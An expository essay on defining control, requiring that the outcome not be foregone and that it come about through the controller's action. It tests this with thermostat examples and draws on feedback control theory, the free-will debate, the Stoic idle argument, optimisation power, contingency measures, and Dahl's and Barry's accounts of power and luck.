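# Defining control: why the outcome must be open and the controller must act

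## The definition and the cases it has to sort

Control is a relation between an entity and a state of affairs. A driver controls the speed of a car, a thermostat controls the temperature of a room, and a majority shareholder controls a company. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers, political scientists and philosophers of action do not all mean the same thing by "control", but they all need to distinguish it from merely getting the result one wanted. For example, someone who orders the sea to withdraw at high tide will see it withdraw within a few hours, but not because of the order.

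Under one definition, an entity controls an outcome only if the outcome was not inevitable and the entity's own action brought it about.

The entity, which may be a person or a device, is the *controller*. The *outcome* is the state of affairs in question, such as a room being at 20 degrees. An outcome is *foregone* if it comes about whatever the controller does, and the *openness condition* requires that it not be foregone. The *default outcome* is what happens if the controller does nothing. The *action condition* requires that the outcome come about through the controller's action and that it not be the default outcome.

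Two more terms come from engineering. A *disturbance* is an influence other than the controller that would change the outcome, such as frost against the wall or an open window. A *reference value* is the value at which a controller tends to hold a variable, such as the number on a thermostat's dial. Both ideas appear in a passage from Katsuhiko Ogata's 1970 textbook that Powers and Leach (1995) quote in *Defining control*. Ogata describes feedback control as an operation that, "in the presence of disturbances, tends to reduce the difference" between a system's output and its reference input, and that works from that difference.

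Formal logic has a condition similar to openness. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 9*, a set of course notes on the logic of "seeing to it that", introduces a "deliberative" sense of the phrase, in which an agent sees to it that A only if A could have turned out false. Otherwise, circumstances had already settled A and the agent had no real choice.

### Three rooms

Picture three rooms, each at 20 degrees, each with a thermostat on the wall and the dial at 20.

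In the winter room, there is frost outside and the thermostat works. The thermostat starts the boiler when the air cools below 20 degrees and stops it once the air has warmed up. If the thermostat did nothing, the boiler would stay off and the room would cool to perhaps 6 degrees by morning.

The thermostat in the dummy room looks the same, but it isn't connected to anything. A central plant keeps the room at 20 degrees, and would keep it there even if somebody turned the dial to 12 or 28.

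The mild-day room has a working thermostat of the same make as the winter room's. The outdoor temperature also happens to be 20 degrees, so the room is at 20 degrees without heating and the boiler never starts.

The winter thermostat meets both conditions. The temperature was open, since the device could have left the boiler off or run it all night, and the default outcome was a cold room. The dummy thermostat fails both because none of its settings makes any difference, so the 20 degrees are foregone relative to it. An outcome is foregone only relative to some controller, and the same 20 degrees are open for the plant in the basement, which meets both conditions.

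The mild-day room is a harder case. Its thermostat can fire the boiler and heat the room to 26 degrees, so the outcome is open. But 20 degrees is the default outcome, and the thermostat did nothing to bring it about. It therefore fails the action condition, and by the definition it does not control the temperature that day. Many people will object, because the thermostat works and would have responded to a cold snap. Such readiness without intervention is standby control, and it is a serious challenge to the action condition. Openness is disputable too, since a thermostat set to 20 will not fire the boiler in a room already at 20. Whether the outcome counts as open depends on whether one considers everything the device can do or only what its present setting allows.

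Some notation shows how the two conditions are related. Let X be the set of things the controller can do, including doing nothing, which we call 0. Let a be what the controller actually does, and let O(x) mean "the outcome occurs if the controller does x".

- Openness: O(x) is false for at least one x in X.
- Action: O(a) is true, the outcome comes about through a, and O(0) is false.

Since 0 belongs to X, anything that satisfies the action condition also satisfies the openness condition, so there can be no fourth room in which a thermostat satisfies only the action condition.

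Stating openness separately is useful in practice because it distinguishes two kinds of failure. The dummy thermostat could not have made a difference, while the idle one could have but didn't need to. A building manager would remove the dummy and keep the idle one. Stating openness separately also matters logically because the entailment depends entirely on the requirement that O(0) be false. If we drop that requirement and ask only whether the controller's action produced the outcome, there is a fourth possible room, where the thermostat provides the heat while a second system waits to take over if the thermostat stops.

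### Attempts to define the word

Existing definitions of control are surprisingly poor for such a common word. In 1995 William Powers, an engineer who had built a theory of behaviour on feedback loops, asked the members of a mailing list to look up how reference works defined the term. Powers and Leach report that when Bill Leach checked his own books, one electronics dictionary gave five senses of "control", including a variable resistor and a part of an alarm system, and another had no entry. A third member contributed a textbook on motors in which to control an object is to manipulate it so that it serves a certain purpose. Powers objected that this leaves out whose purpose is involved and how one uses a thing for a purpose. He and Leach were judging these books against their own theory, so their criticism is partly partisan. Still, one could not use the motor textbook's definition to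 tell the winter room from the dummy room without already knowing what "manipulate" required.

A more searching attempt came from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt. tsvibt (2022), in *Control*, opens with the admission that he cannot define control or point at it except with a cloud of related words. He wants the concept for a particular job, which is to help explain what determines the directions in which a mind ends up pushing the world. He offers four candidate definitions, in which an "element" is roughly anything that plays a part in a mind's workings:

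- an element makes another element do something;
- an element determines the behaviour of an assembly of elements, or the outcome of that behaviour, where "determines" may be causal, counterfactual, evidential or logical;
- an element modifies the state of an element;
- an element selects something according to a criterion.

None of these candidates satisfies Benson-Tilsen. "Makes", "determines", "modifies" and "selects" are everyday notions that need explaining about as much as "control" does. One could define them precisely in terms of causes, but he thinks this would leave something out. A man who says that his desire for ice cream is controlling where he walks may be explaining his route by the fact that he picks whatever actions lead to ice cream, and explanations in general need not be about causes. The candidates may also be too broad. If a person receives a message and revises a belief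 by some sensible rule, several of them imply that the message controls the person. He finds this a little counterintuitive, though he allows that it might be right.

Richard Kennaway replied in the comments that control is what control systems do, which is to hold some measurable property at or near a reference value despite other influences that would change it. Ice that freezes in a crack splits the rock but does not control it. Slateworkers traditionally use this effect by leaving quarried slabs out in water in the winter cold so that the frost splits them into thin sheets. The workers are engaged in control, because they do whatever is necessary to get the slate into the form they want, but the water is not. An avalanche determines what happens to the village in its path, but it would come down the same way if the village were not there, and it would not veer towards the village if the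 village lay slightly to one side. Kennaway classes this as causation without control. Selection by a criterion is only part of control, because the thing selected has to be an action and the criterion has to be that the action brings the variable closer to its reference value.

These cases are also a problem for the two-condition definition. The slabs would not have split without the frost, and they would not have been lying in water without the workers. Both the workers and the frost made the difference, so we cannot use a test of difference-making to choose between them. The winter room has the same structure, with the boiler in place of the frost. The boiler heats the room, but nobody would call it the controller.

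The avalanche is harder to classify. It has no alternatives, so "whatever the controller does" covers only one course of events. On that reading, the village's ruin was foregone and the avalanche fails the openness condition. But we could also count the snow staying on the slope as the avalanche doing nothing. Then the village would have stood by default and the snow knocked it down, so the avalanche meets both conditions. To exclude avalanches, the definition must either restrict what counts as action or rely on its "only if", which says the conditions are necessary for control without implying that they are sufficient.

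Kennaway's own list is longer. For control to be present there must be

1. a variable to be controlled;
2. a means of sensing that variable;
3. a reference value for it;
4. a range of available actions that influence it;
5. a rule that picks an action from the sensed value and the reference value, such that the action always tends to reduce the difference between them.

Kennaway leaves it as an exercise to find all five in a thermostat. In the winter room they are the air temperature, the sensor behind the cover, the number on the dial, whether the boiler is on or off, and the switch that starts it when the room is too cold. The dummy thermostat may well have a sensor and certainly has a dial, but nothing it can do affects the temperature, so it fails the fourth requirement. So far, his list and the two conditions agree.

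The list and the action condition give different results for the mild day. All five things on the list are present, as in winter, and the rule prescribes no heating for a room already at its reference value. The idle thermostat is therefore a working control system according to the list, but it does not control the temperature according to the action condition. It is unclear how Kennaway himself would classify this case, because his opening phrase refers to other influences, and on a mild day there are none to resist. But the list describes equipment and a rule, which the device keeps from day to day, whereas the two conditions concern what happened on one occasion.

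Benson-Tilsen replied to the list, "This notion of control is fine but doesn't answer the question". Kennaway held that a mind pushes the world towards its purposes, which are the reference values of its control systems. Benson-Tilsen granted that this would do if the mind is made of control systems and if one knew where their reference values are and how they combine, but pointed out that nobody knows this. One would want to identify the part of a mind that does the comparing, and to know where the reference value comes from and where the mind gets the language in which it states that value. Kennaway added that, on the theory he had in mind, body and mind consist of a great many control systems in layers, with the higher ones setting reference values for the lower. He conceded that the upper layers are speculative and that no one has even a conjecture about how the hierarchy gets built.

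The disagreement is more about what the concept of control is for than about what control is. A thermostat's reference value comes from whoever turned the dial, and for most purposes that is all we need to know. Benson-Tilsen's inquiry starts with the question of where a mind's reference value comes from. The two-condition definition would not help him either, because it applies only once a controller and an outcome have been specified, and he had mostly kept outcomes out of his candidates on purpose. He wanted the concept to cover the decision-making machinery that two agents might share even if their different goals led to different outcomes. A definition tied to particular outcomes does not cover that shared machinery, but it does give an answer about each of the three rooms.

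### Having control and exercising it

The disagreement over the mild-day room arises partly because the verb "control" is ambiguous. "The thermostat controls the temperature" can mean that it has the power to do so, or that it is now using that power.

Joshua Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, a book on the philosophy of action, distinguishes having control from exercising it and treats having it as more basic: "In order to exercise control, agents must have control." Agents exercise control when a plan drives and guides what they do. They have control when they are poised to carry out the plan repeatedly, even in somewhat unfavourable circumstances. Shepherd argues for this order by first trying to define the exercise of control directly, as behaviour that matches the agent's plan and that the plan caused in a non-deviant way. "Non-deviant" is meant to exclude accidental success,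 such as a home run that a hopeless batter hits with his eyes shut. But if "non-deviant" can only be explained as "controlled", the definition is circular, and Shepherd turns to the possession of control to avoid this. His account concerns agents with plans, so it does not apply to thermostats as it stands, but the distinction between having and exercising control does.

Lawmakers sometimes count unused power as control. The US rules on foreign investment define control as a power, direct or indirect, "whether or not exercised", which may rest on a majority or a dominant minority of the votes in a company (eCFR, 2026, under *Control*). A shareholder with 60 per cent of the votes who has never attended a meeting controls the company in this sense. This definition is sensible for a regulator, since by the time the shareholder votes it may be too late to object.

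The two-condition definition is about exercising control, since its action condition requires that something came about through what the controller did. We can therefore consistently say that the mild-day thermostat has control of the temperature but is not exercising it. This makes the verdict on that room much easier to accept, but some doubt remains, because a person who says on a mild day that the heating is under control does not seem to be talking only about what would happen in January.

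The openness condition alone does not define having control, because a person may be able to spoil an outcome without being able to secure it. Suppose a tenant in the winter room can affect the temperature only by opening a window. She can ruin the 20 degrees whenever she likes, so the outcome is open for her. But if the boiler broke down, she could not bring the room back to 20.

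## What the outcome must be uncertain relative to

Whether the temperature of the winter room is open depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold fixed the weather, the walls, the dial and the wiring, the room will be at 20 degrees. If we let the thermostat's behaviour vary, the room might be at 6 or 26. Calling an outcome "not foregone" therefore has meaning only relative to a *baseline*, the set of possibilities against which we judge it.

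There are four candidates:

1. Physical indeterminism: the outcome is open if the past and the laws of nature allow a future without it.
2. Somebody's ignorance: the outcome is open if a particular person, given what she knows, cannot tell whether it will happen.
3. The controller's actions: the outcome is open if something the controller can do would lead to a different result, with everything else as it is.
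4. Disturbances and starting states: the outcome is open if some weather, or some starting temperature, would prevent it while the controller did nothing.

Ignorance of the outcome is the easiest candidate to rule out. A new tenant who doesn't know that the dummy thermostat is disconnected may be unsure whether her room will be warm tomorrow, but her doubt doesn't give the dummy any control. The winter thermostat still has control even if an engineer who has serviced it for years is sure that the room will be warm. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) that the word "could" makes it easy to confuse ignorance with power. In his example, someone who says she could have a heart attack at any time is giving a probability, but if she said she could have one "any time I wanted to", she would be claiming an ability.

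Some extra notation helps distinguish the last two baselines. Let d stand for the conditions the controller faces, and let O(x, d) mean "the outcome occurs if the controller does x in conditions d". When the controller's actions are the baseline, we keep d as it actually is and vary x. When disturbances are the baseline, we set x to 0 and vary d.

The openness condition is about x, because variation in d is not enough for control. An unheated shed with a dummy thermostat on its wall will be at 20 degrees on some days and not on others, so its temperature is open relative to the weather, but nothing the dummy does affects that temperature. Engineers care about d because they judge a controller by how well it works under many conditions.

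### Determinism

Physical indeterminism needs closer examination because many philosophers think that control over one's own actions depends on it. *Determinism* is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails its state at every other time. If determinism is true and physical indeterminism is the baseline, every outcome is settled in advance, so nothing has ever controlled anything.

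The *consequence argument* is the best-known argument that determinism leaves us no alternatives. Van Inwagen writes in *Thinking about Free Will* that he had the idea in 1965, when a fellow graduate student told him that most philosophers thought free will and determinism were compatible. He then had great difficulty publishing it because referees thought the conclusion was known to be false.

Suppose that Alice lives in a deterministic world and is going to remain in prison. To be able to escape, she must be able to bring about a future in which she escapes. Any such future either breaks off abruptly from the actual past, follows from a past that differs from ours all the way back to the Big Bang, or has different laws of nature. Alice cannot bring about any of these futures, so she is not able to escape.

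*Freedom and the Open Future*, a paper in *Analytic Philosophy*, gives a formal version. Let H describe the whole world at some time before there were any agents, let L be the laws of nature, and let p be any truth, such as that Alice stays in her cell. Np means that p is true and that whether p is true is not, never was and never will be up to anyone.

1. N(H and L).
2. Necessarily, if H and L, then p. This follows from determinism.
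3. Therefore, Np.

The last step uses a rule called Transfer, under which if one truth is up to nobody and entails a second, the second is also up to nobody. Van Inwagen originally used a looser rule, to which Thomas McKay and David Johnson found counterexamples. Suppose that nobody tosses a certain coin. Nobody could have made sure that it landed heads, or made sure that it landed tails. By the looser rule, it was up to nobody that the coin landed neither heads nor tails, but anyone could have changed that by tossing it.

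*The Consequence Argument*, a set of online notes, restates the reasoning using the word "control". I have no control over the laws or the world before my birth, so I have no control over whatever they entail, including what I do now.

David Lewis replied that he was able to do something such that, if he did it, a law would not have held, but that he was not able to break a law. This distinction gives his followers an answer on either reading of "up to". If a thing is up to me only when I can cause it to be otherwise, the first premise is true but Transfer fails, because Alice may be able to cause her own escape without being able to cause a change in the laws. If it is enough that I can do something such that the thing would have been otherwise, the first premise is false. Incompatibilists, who hold that determinism would rule out free will, tend to deny that anyone has even this weaker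 ability. *Freedom and the Open Future* calls the position a stalemate.

Whoever is right, physical indeterminism is a poor baseline for sorting the three rooms. If the world is deterministic, the 20 degrees counts as settled in advance in all of them. If it is indeterministic, some chance event might stop the plant that heats the dummy room, so the temperature there would count as open even though the dummy has no effect on it. Incompatibilists can fairly reply that by free will they often mean the kind of control that moral responsibility requires, and that thermostats aren't morally responsible for anything. But that is a reason to add a requirement for people to a more general kind of control, which thermostats can have.

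### The idle argument

A much older argument concerns whether there is any point in acting. Cicero (1914), in *de Fato*, a work from 44 BC of which only part survives, reports it as the "idle" argument, so called because anyone who accepted it would do nothing for the rest of his life. Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus (apud Eus., Praep. Ev. VI 8) a Source*, sets out its structure, which in the case of a sick man is as follows:

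1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

*On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) describes the argument as an attempt to show that trying to control one's fate is futile, and notes that philosophers still discuss it.

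The first premise denies that the doctor is necessary for recovery, and the second denies that the doctor is sufficient. Ferreira therefore takes "no point" to mean that two things are not both true: that you will recover if you call the doctor, and that you will not recover if you don't. If a is calling the doctor and 0 is staying in bed, this denies that O(a) is true while O(0) is false. The idle argument is thus an attempt to prove that nobody ever meets the action condition.

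The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, but he rejected the argument. He said that some events are fated together. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, we cannot add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman", because his sleeping with a woman is fated too. Nor can we say that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent, since wrestling requires one. A patient's visit to the doctor may likewise be fated just as much as his recovery.

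Diogenianus, a hostile ancient writer, preserved another of Chrysippus's examples. Someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave the ring unmarked. It would be absurd for Hegesarchus to fight with his arms down because of the prediction, since it depends on how well he guards himself. Ferreira thinks the example answered a slightly different objection, about praise and blame.

Chrysippus finds the mistake in the first premise, which moves from "you will certainly recover" to "you will recover whatever you do". Determinism implies only the former, so an outcome can be determined without being foregone. If determinism is true, the distant past fixed tonight's frost, the firing of the boiler and the 20 degrees in the winter room. But it fixed them as a sequence in which the boiler heats the room, and O(0) is still false.

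Diogenianus thought this inconsistent. He held that what is fated happens whether we want it or not, while what depends on us comes about through our effort and fails through our neglect, so nothing can be both. His account of what depends on us is very close to the two conditions. But he defined fated events as those that happen whatever we want, which made each of them a foregone conclusion, and Chrysippus had no reason to accept that definition.

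Chrysippus allowed that some events are "simple". His example, in Cicero's report, is that Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does. Interpreters have found this puzzling, since Socrates died by drinking hemlock. David Sedley suggests that the day of his death was fixed but not the manner. Had Socrates escaped from prison, he would have been recaptured, or fallen ill, and died on the same day. On this reading, simple events are foregone outcomes. Susanne Bobzien objects that we would then have no way of telling which events are simple, and a sick man could say that his death might be one of them. This is a difficulty if fate is our only guide, but medical evidence about whether a treatment works is also evidence about whether the man's death is simple.

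Ferreira suggests instead that "simple" and "complex" apply to descriptions of events. Whether an outcome is uncertain also depends on how it is described. With any thermostat, the winter room is certain to be between minus 50 and plus 50 degrees tomorrow but not certain to be at 20, even though air at 20 degrees fits both descriptions.

Carneades, of the rival Academy, was not satisfied with Chrysippus's reply. He argued that if everything has prior causes, then all events are linked and happen by necessity, and nothing is in our power. But some things are in our power, so not everything happens by fate. This is close to the consequence argument, and pointing out that events are fated together does not answer it. Chrysippus had a different reply to this kind of argument. Someone who pushes a cylinder starts it moving, but it rolls because of its own shape. Likewise, an outside impression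 prompts a person's response, but the response also depends on the person's nature. The winter thermostat is like the cylinder, since cold air triggers it but its wiring determines what it does next.

### The choice as a link in the chain

Determined outcomes seem foregone even if they are not. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Timeless Control*, thinks this is because people imagine a "Determinator" which, at 6:00 in the morning, writes down what you will choose at 7:00 and, separately, whether the lamp will be on at 7:02. In this picture, your choice and the lamp have a common cause but neither causes the other, so a different choice would have made no difference to the lamp. Yudkowsky says this causal diagram is wrong. The world at 6:00 affects the lamp at 7:02 through what happens at 7:00, so changing the choice in the diagram also changes the lamp.

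The Determinator's world has the same structure as the dummy room, where the plant sets the temperature independently of what the thermostat does, and the world Yudkowsky describes has the same structure as the winter room.

He also rejects the idea that to control the future is to change it. A lamp can be off at 7:00 and on at 7:02, but the lamp at 7:02 cannot first be off and later be on. A single moment could change only within a second kind of time, and the same problem would then arise for moments of that time. We can instead change what he calls the *future-in-isolation* of some part of the world, meaning what would happen to it if nobody acted on it from outside. The future-in-isolation of a rock rolling downhill is to reach the bottom. Once somebody stops it, its future-in-isolation is to stay where it is. This is the same as the default outcome, and Yudkowsky stresses that we calculate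 it and that it need never happen.

If physics allows a controller to do only one thing, we still need to say what belongs in X, the set of things it can do. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky answers by describing a simple planning program. The program starts from the present state, works out where each available action would lead and labels those states "reachable". It then repeats this from each reachable state until it finds a way to the goal. To choose, it has to suppose that it takes each of several actions, and it doesn't know which one it will output until it has finished. So "I could do it" means roughly that some course of action would get me there if I wanted. In this sense, a man may be able to step off a cliff even though it is physically impossible that he will choose to. Yudkowsky argues that randomness would not give the man more control, since somebody who decided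 at random could hardly be in control of anything.

This account fits a thermostat less well because a thermostat doesn't compare possible actions. Its switch has one response to each temperature, and we have to list the alternatives ourselves by looking at the hardware. That is why one could dispute whether the outcome in the mild-day room was open.

Incompatibilists deny that "could if I wanted" is enough. Helen Steward's *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) argues that for animals, including people, to act is to settle a question that was still open, such as whether a leg will move. If the past and the laws of nature had already settled it, the animal would have nothing left to settle. Since animals do move themselves, Steward concludes that determinism is false.

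*Freedom and the Open Future* goes further, arguing that if it was already true a million years ago that Jill would do a certain thing in 2030, then whether she would do it was already settled, even in an indeterministic world. For Jill to settle it herself, "Jill will do it" and "Jill will not do it" must both be false until she acts. Anyone who accepts Steward's idea of settling and this reasoning therefore needs much more than indeterminism.

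Compatibilists have tried to keep the idea of settling without this result. Steward allows them only a weak version, in which the state of the universe a thousand years ago and its state a million years ago can both settle what I do tomorrow. Clancy (2013), in *A Strong Compatibilist Account of Settling*, agrees that this version is inadequate but argues that compatibilists can give a better one.

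In *AJP Book Note*, a review of Steward's book, Eagle finds no commitment to her strong kind of settling in his own concept of agency. He does think that if something else settles the outcome when he acts, it must do so through his action rather than bypass him. The winter room and the dummy room differ in this way. He adds that if physics found deterministic laws governing every particle in animals' bodies, we would still call animals agents. People likewise kept the concept of adaptation after they stopped thinking that a well-adapted animal must have a designer.

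Eagle's reply seems right about the kind of control that thermostats and animals share. It is less conclusive about moral responsibility, because people could keep using a word that no longer applied. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that van Inwagen cites, 59.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, though he suspects that many of them meant only that determinism is compatible with responsibility.

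### The reliable controller

Another puzzle does not depend on physics. A good thermostat makes it very likely that the room will be at 20 degrees, and a perfect one makes it certain. If control requires an uncertain outcome, a thermostat has less control over the temperature the better it works, and a perfect one has none.

The puzzle comes from counting the controller's own behaviour among the facts we hold fixed. We have to judge the uncertainty without including the controller's action. Without the boiler, the room would be at 6 degrees in winter, so the outcome was open, however dependable the thermostat is.

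"Uncertain" is also slightly misleading here, because the outcome only has to be something that would not happen regardless of what the controller does. An unheated room will certainly get cold on a freezing night, so a warm room meets this condition.

Van Inwagen accepts a similar result for people, because he judges openness by what a person is able to do given her actual reasons. If she sees that the reasons for A clearly outweigh those for B, he argues, she is not able to do B. Likewise, someone who answers the telephone automatically was not able to let it ring. On his view, free choices are therefore rare, and people of very steady judgement would seem to make the fewest. Daniel Dennett thanked him for "the lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism", meaning that the conclusion is absurd enough to refute the premises. The difficulty disappears if we let the person's actions vary instead,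 because the telephone would have gone on ringing if she had not picked it up, however predictable it was that she would.

### What the openness condition adds

Leaving the action out means considering O(0). The action condition already refers to O(0), so it entails the openness condition whenever doing nothing is an option.

Some things do not have that option. For example, a storage heater might have low and high settings but no off switch. Either setting would keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees tonight, and without the heater the room would fall to 6. If the default outcome is what would happen without the heater, then the heater meets the action condition. But it fails the openness condition, because it cannot do anything that would leave the room cold. This seems right, because the heater warms the room without controlling whether it is warm. The same is true of the avalanche if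 it cannot stay on the slope. The openness condition is therefore needed to exclude causes that have no alternative, since the action condition can admit them.

It is also useful before anyone has acted. A patient deciding whether to call a doctor can ask whether her recovery depends on anything she might do, though she can't yet ask whether it came about through the call.

The condition must be adjusted slightly to allow for chance. Suppose the plant heating the dummy room breaks down one night in a hundred. A temperature of 20 degrees is then not strictly foregone, but its probability is 99 per cent wherever the dummy's dial is set. Openness should therefore mean that the probability of the outcome differs between at least two of the controller's options. When those options are acting and not acting, psychologists call the difference in probability contingency.

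### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a number that makes the baseline explicit. An optimisation process, in his sense, is anything that steers the world towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. To measure its power, we need the order of preference and a way of weighting the possible outcomes, such as counting them. We then find the share p of outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened. The optimisation power is

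log₂(1/p) bits,

so each further bit means that the target is half the size. The result tells us how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimisation process around. This also deals with the reliable controller, since p does not depend on how reliable the controller is.

Suppose that without heating the winter room would be in the right band of 19 to 21 degrees for one hour in 16 over the year. If we count every temperature in the band as equally good, p is 1/16 and an hour in the band represents 4 bits. If the room would always be in the band without heating, p is 1 and an hour there represents 0 bits. Other baselines, with invented but plausible shares of hours in the same band, give different figures for the same room.

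| Baseline: the room unheated | Share of hours in the band | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 1 in 16 | 4 |
| May | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| November | 1 in 256 | 8 |
| The mild day | all | 0 |
| A freezing night | none | no finite figure |

The mild-day thermostat therefore has a figure of 0 against that day's weather and 4 against the year's, and the difference comes entirely from our choice of baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) specifies the baseline separately, as a "default distribution" that can represent what we expect if we don't act or if we take some standard action.

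The figure also depends on which processes we imagine removing. In the original essay Yudkowsky removes every optimisation process. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, reposted the essay with a summary in which we remove only the process we are measuring. The choice makes no difference for the winter room. In the dummy room, if we remove both the thermostat and the plant, the room is in the band for one hour in 16 and the figure is 4 bits. If we remove only the thermostat, the plant keeps the room warm and the figure is 0. We need the second calculation to find out what a particular controller contributes, although it gives a misleading figure where a backup would have taken over.

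One commenter on the original essay also objected that the figure mostly reflects the size of the space of possibilities. Landing in the best of 32 equally weighted temperature bands counts as 5 bits, but adding 32 more bands that the room never reaches raises this to 6. Kennaway, commenting on MinibearRex's repost, asked whether the measure should be a rate in bits per second, since a fixed number suits a one-off problem. He acknowledged a drawback, since a desk calculator would not become intelligent if it ran a billion times faster. A rate would better suit a thermostat, which works hour after hour. But we could not simply add 4 bits for every hour, because an unheated room that is at 20 degrees at noon is quite likely to be at 20 degrees at one o'clock.

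A high figure does not prove that anything was controlling the temperature. Yudkowsky considers it strong evidence of an optimisation process, but another commenter pointed out that this depends on what such a process would have achieved. If an optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against one, even though the result had less than one chance in a thousand of happening without one. Measured against the year, an unheated room that drifts into the band for an hour on an autumn afternoon gets the same 4 bits as a room whose thermostat has been working all day.

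## Getting the desired result without controlling it

An hour at 20 degrees feels the same whether or not a thermostat produced it. To find out what the thermostat contributes, we have to compare how often the room is comfortable with it and how often the room would be comfortable without it. Let "comfortable" mean between 19 and 21 degrees, and suppose that one April a room with a working thermostat and the room with the dummy are both comfortable 95 per cent of the time. If we switched off the working thermostat, its room would be comfortable only 10 per cent of the time, but if we removed the dummy, the other room would still be comfortable 95 per cent of the time.

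*Contingency*, written ΔP and read "delta P", is the difference between the two probabilities:

ΔP = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome without action).

For the working thermostat, ΔP is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. For the dummy it is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0.

Psychologists have long proposed that people use ΔP to work out what causes what. On the usual reading, given by Buehner et al. (2003), people estimate both probabilities from observed frequencies and treat the candidate as producing the effect if ΔP is noticeably above zero. *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes* (Jenkins and Ward, 1965) uses ΔP to define control as the difference between an outcome's probability given one response and its probability given another. The larger the difference, the greater the control, and if there is no difference, there is no control.

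Their version compares two responses, so it is close to the openness condition as adjusted for chance. It can give a different result from a comparison with doing nothing. For the storage heater with no off switch, the contingency between setting and comfort is 0, but it is 1 if we compare the heater with no heater on a freezing night.

Counting the cases that seem to fit cannot replace comparing probabilities. In an example from Jenkins and Ward, eight of ten blue-eyed people are blond, and so are four of five brown-eyed people. Nine of the fifteen people fit the idea that blue eyes go with blond hair and brown eyes with brown hair, and six do not. But the proportion of blonds is the same in both groups (8/10 = 4/5), so ΔP is zero. More people fit the idea than not simply because blue eyes and blond hair are both common in this sample.

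### Power over other people

The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in almost the same way in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He was looking for the basic idea behind "power", "influence" and "control", which he used interchangeably. In one of his examples, a man stands on a street corner and commands all the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but most people would think him mentally ill if he insisted that he had made them do it. A policeman who sends traffic left or right at a junction where most cars go straight ahead has power over the drivers, because he gets them to do something they would not otherwise do.

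To measure this, let p₁ be the probability that B does a certain thing if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. A's power over B in that respect is

M = p₁ − p₂,

where M stands for the German *Macht*. Dahl supposes that his student Jones has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance is still one in a hundred, so M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him, it rises to 99 in a hundred, and M is 0.98.

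Besides the subtraction, Dahl requires that A's act come before B's response and that there be some connection between them. The order of events can change who appears to have control. A company's top officials may comply at once with every policy the president announces, but if the head of the sales department proposed each of those policies to the president beforehand, the president may not be the one running the company. Dahl doesn't define "connection", though it serves much the same purpose as "through the controller's action" in the action condition.

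M can also be negative. Dahl imagines a son who would stay at home on Saturday morning if his father said nothing, but who always goes swimming if his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. For the outcome "the son stays at home", M is −1. Jenkins and Ward ignore the sign, so they would count this as complete control. That seems to overstate the father's control, but it isn't absurd, because once he notices the pattern he can keep his son at home by saying nothing.

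M is harder to apply to a real legislature. Dahl, James March and David Nasatir tried to rank 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. Ideally, they would have compared what the Senate did when a senator worked for a bill, worked against it or did nothing. Nobody had kept systematic records of that, so they used the senators' votes as evidence of what they had done beforehand. In the simplest version of such a measure, a senator's score is the probability that a bill passes when he votes for it minus the probability that it passes when he votes against it.

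Dahl saw that this would give a high score to a *chameleon*, a senator who takes no position in advance, guesses which side will win and votes with it. If he always guesses correctly, every bill he supports passes and every bill he opposes fails, so he gets the highest possible score, 1 − 0 = 1. Yet, ties aside, the Senate would have done the same whatever he did. A *satellite* is a chameleon who copies one powerful colleague. The ranking put Senators George and Hoey in the top group on both foreign policy and taxation. Dahl had no evidence that Hoey followed George, but pointed out that if Hoey had, he would have ranked just as high without influencing anyone.

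Chameleons can be handled by treating their votes as doing nothing, but this requires knowing how senators behaved before the vote, and Dahl doubted that anyone could collect many such observations. He still thought the definition worth keeping because it shows what is wrong with the measures researchers have to use instead. *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* (2015) stresses this distinction between his abstract concept and the measures he adopted for particular studies. The chameleon is a counterexample to the measure but not to the definition, which gives him no power because p₁ and p₂ are equal.

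### Success and luck

The political theorist Brian Barry asked in the title of a 1980 article whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. *Power and Luck* (2012) quotes his definition of power as an "ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction one desires. Someone may get what he wants because he changed the outcome or because it was going to be what he wanted anyway. Barry therefore wrote

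success = luck + decisiveness.

For example, a committee of three, Ann, Ben and Cara, decides by majority whether to pass a motion. Each votes independently and is equally likely to vote for or against it. Ann is *decisive* if changing her vote would change the result, which happens only when Ben and Cara disagree.

| Ben and Cara | Probability | Is Ann decisive? | Ann's chance of getting her way |
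|---|---|---|---|
| Both for | 1/4 | No | 1/2 |
| Both against | 1/4 | No | 1/2 |
| One for, one against | 1/2 | Yes | 1 |

Ann's probability of success is (1/4 × 1/2) + (1/4 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1) = 3/4. She is decisive with probability 1/2. She succeeds by luck with probability 1/4, when Ben and Cara have already settled the matter and happen to agree with her.

Suppose Dan also fills in a ballot, but the clerk always throws it away. Dan is never decisive, yet his vote matches the result half the time. Being on the winning side in half of a long series of votes is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a voter had any influence. More generally, a voter who is decisive with probability D in this kind of committee succeeds with probability D + (1 − D)/2, which is never below 1/2.

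Decisiveness can also be expressed as the contingency, ΔP, between a person's vote and the result. If Ann votes for the motion, it passes unless both the others oppose it, so its probability of passing is 3/4. If she votes against it, it passes only if both the others support it, which has probability 1/4. ΔP is therefore 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, the same as her probability of being decisive.

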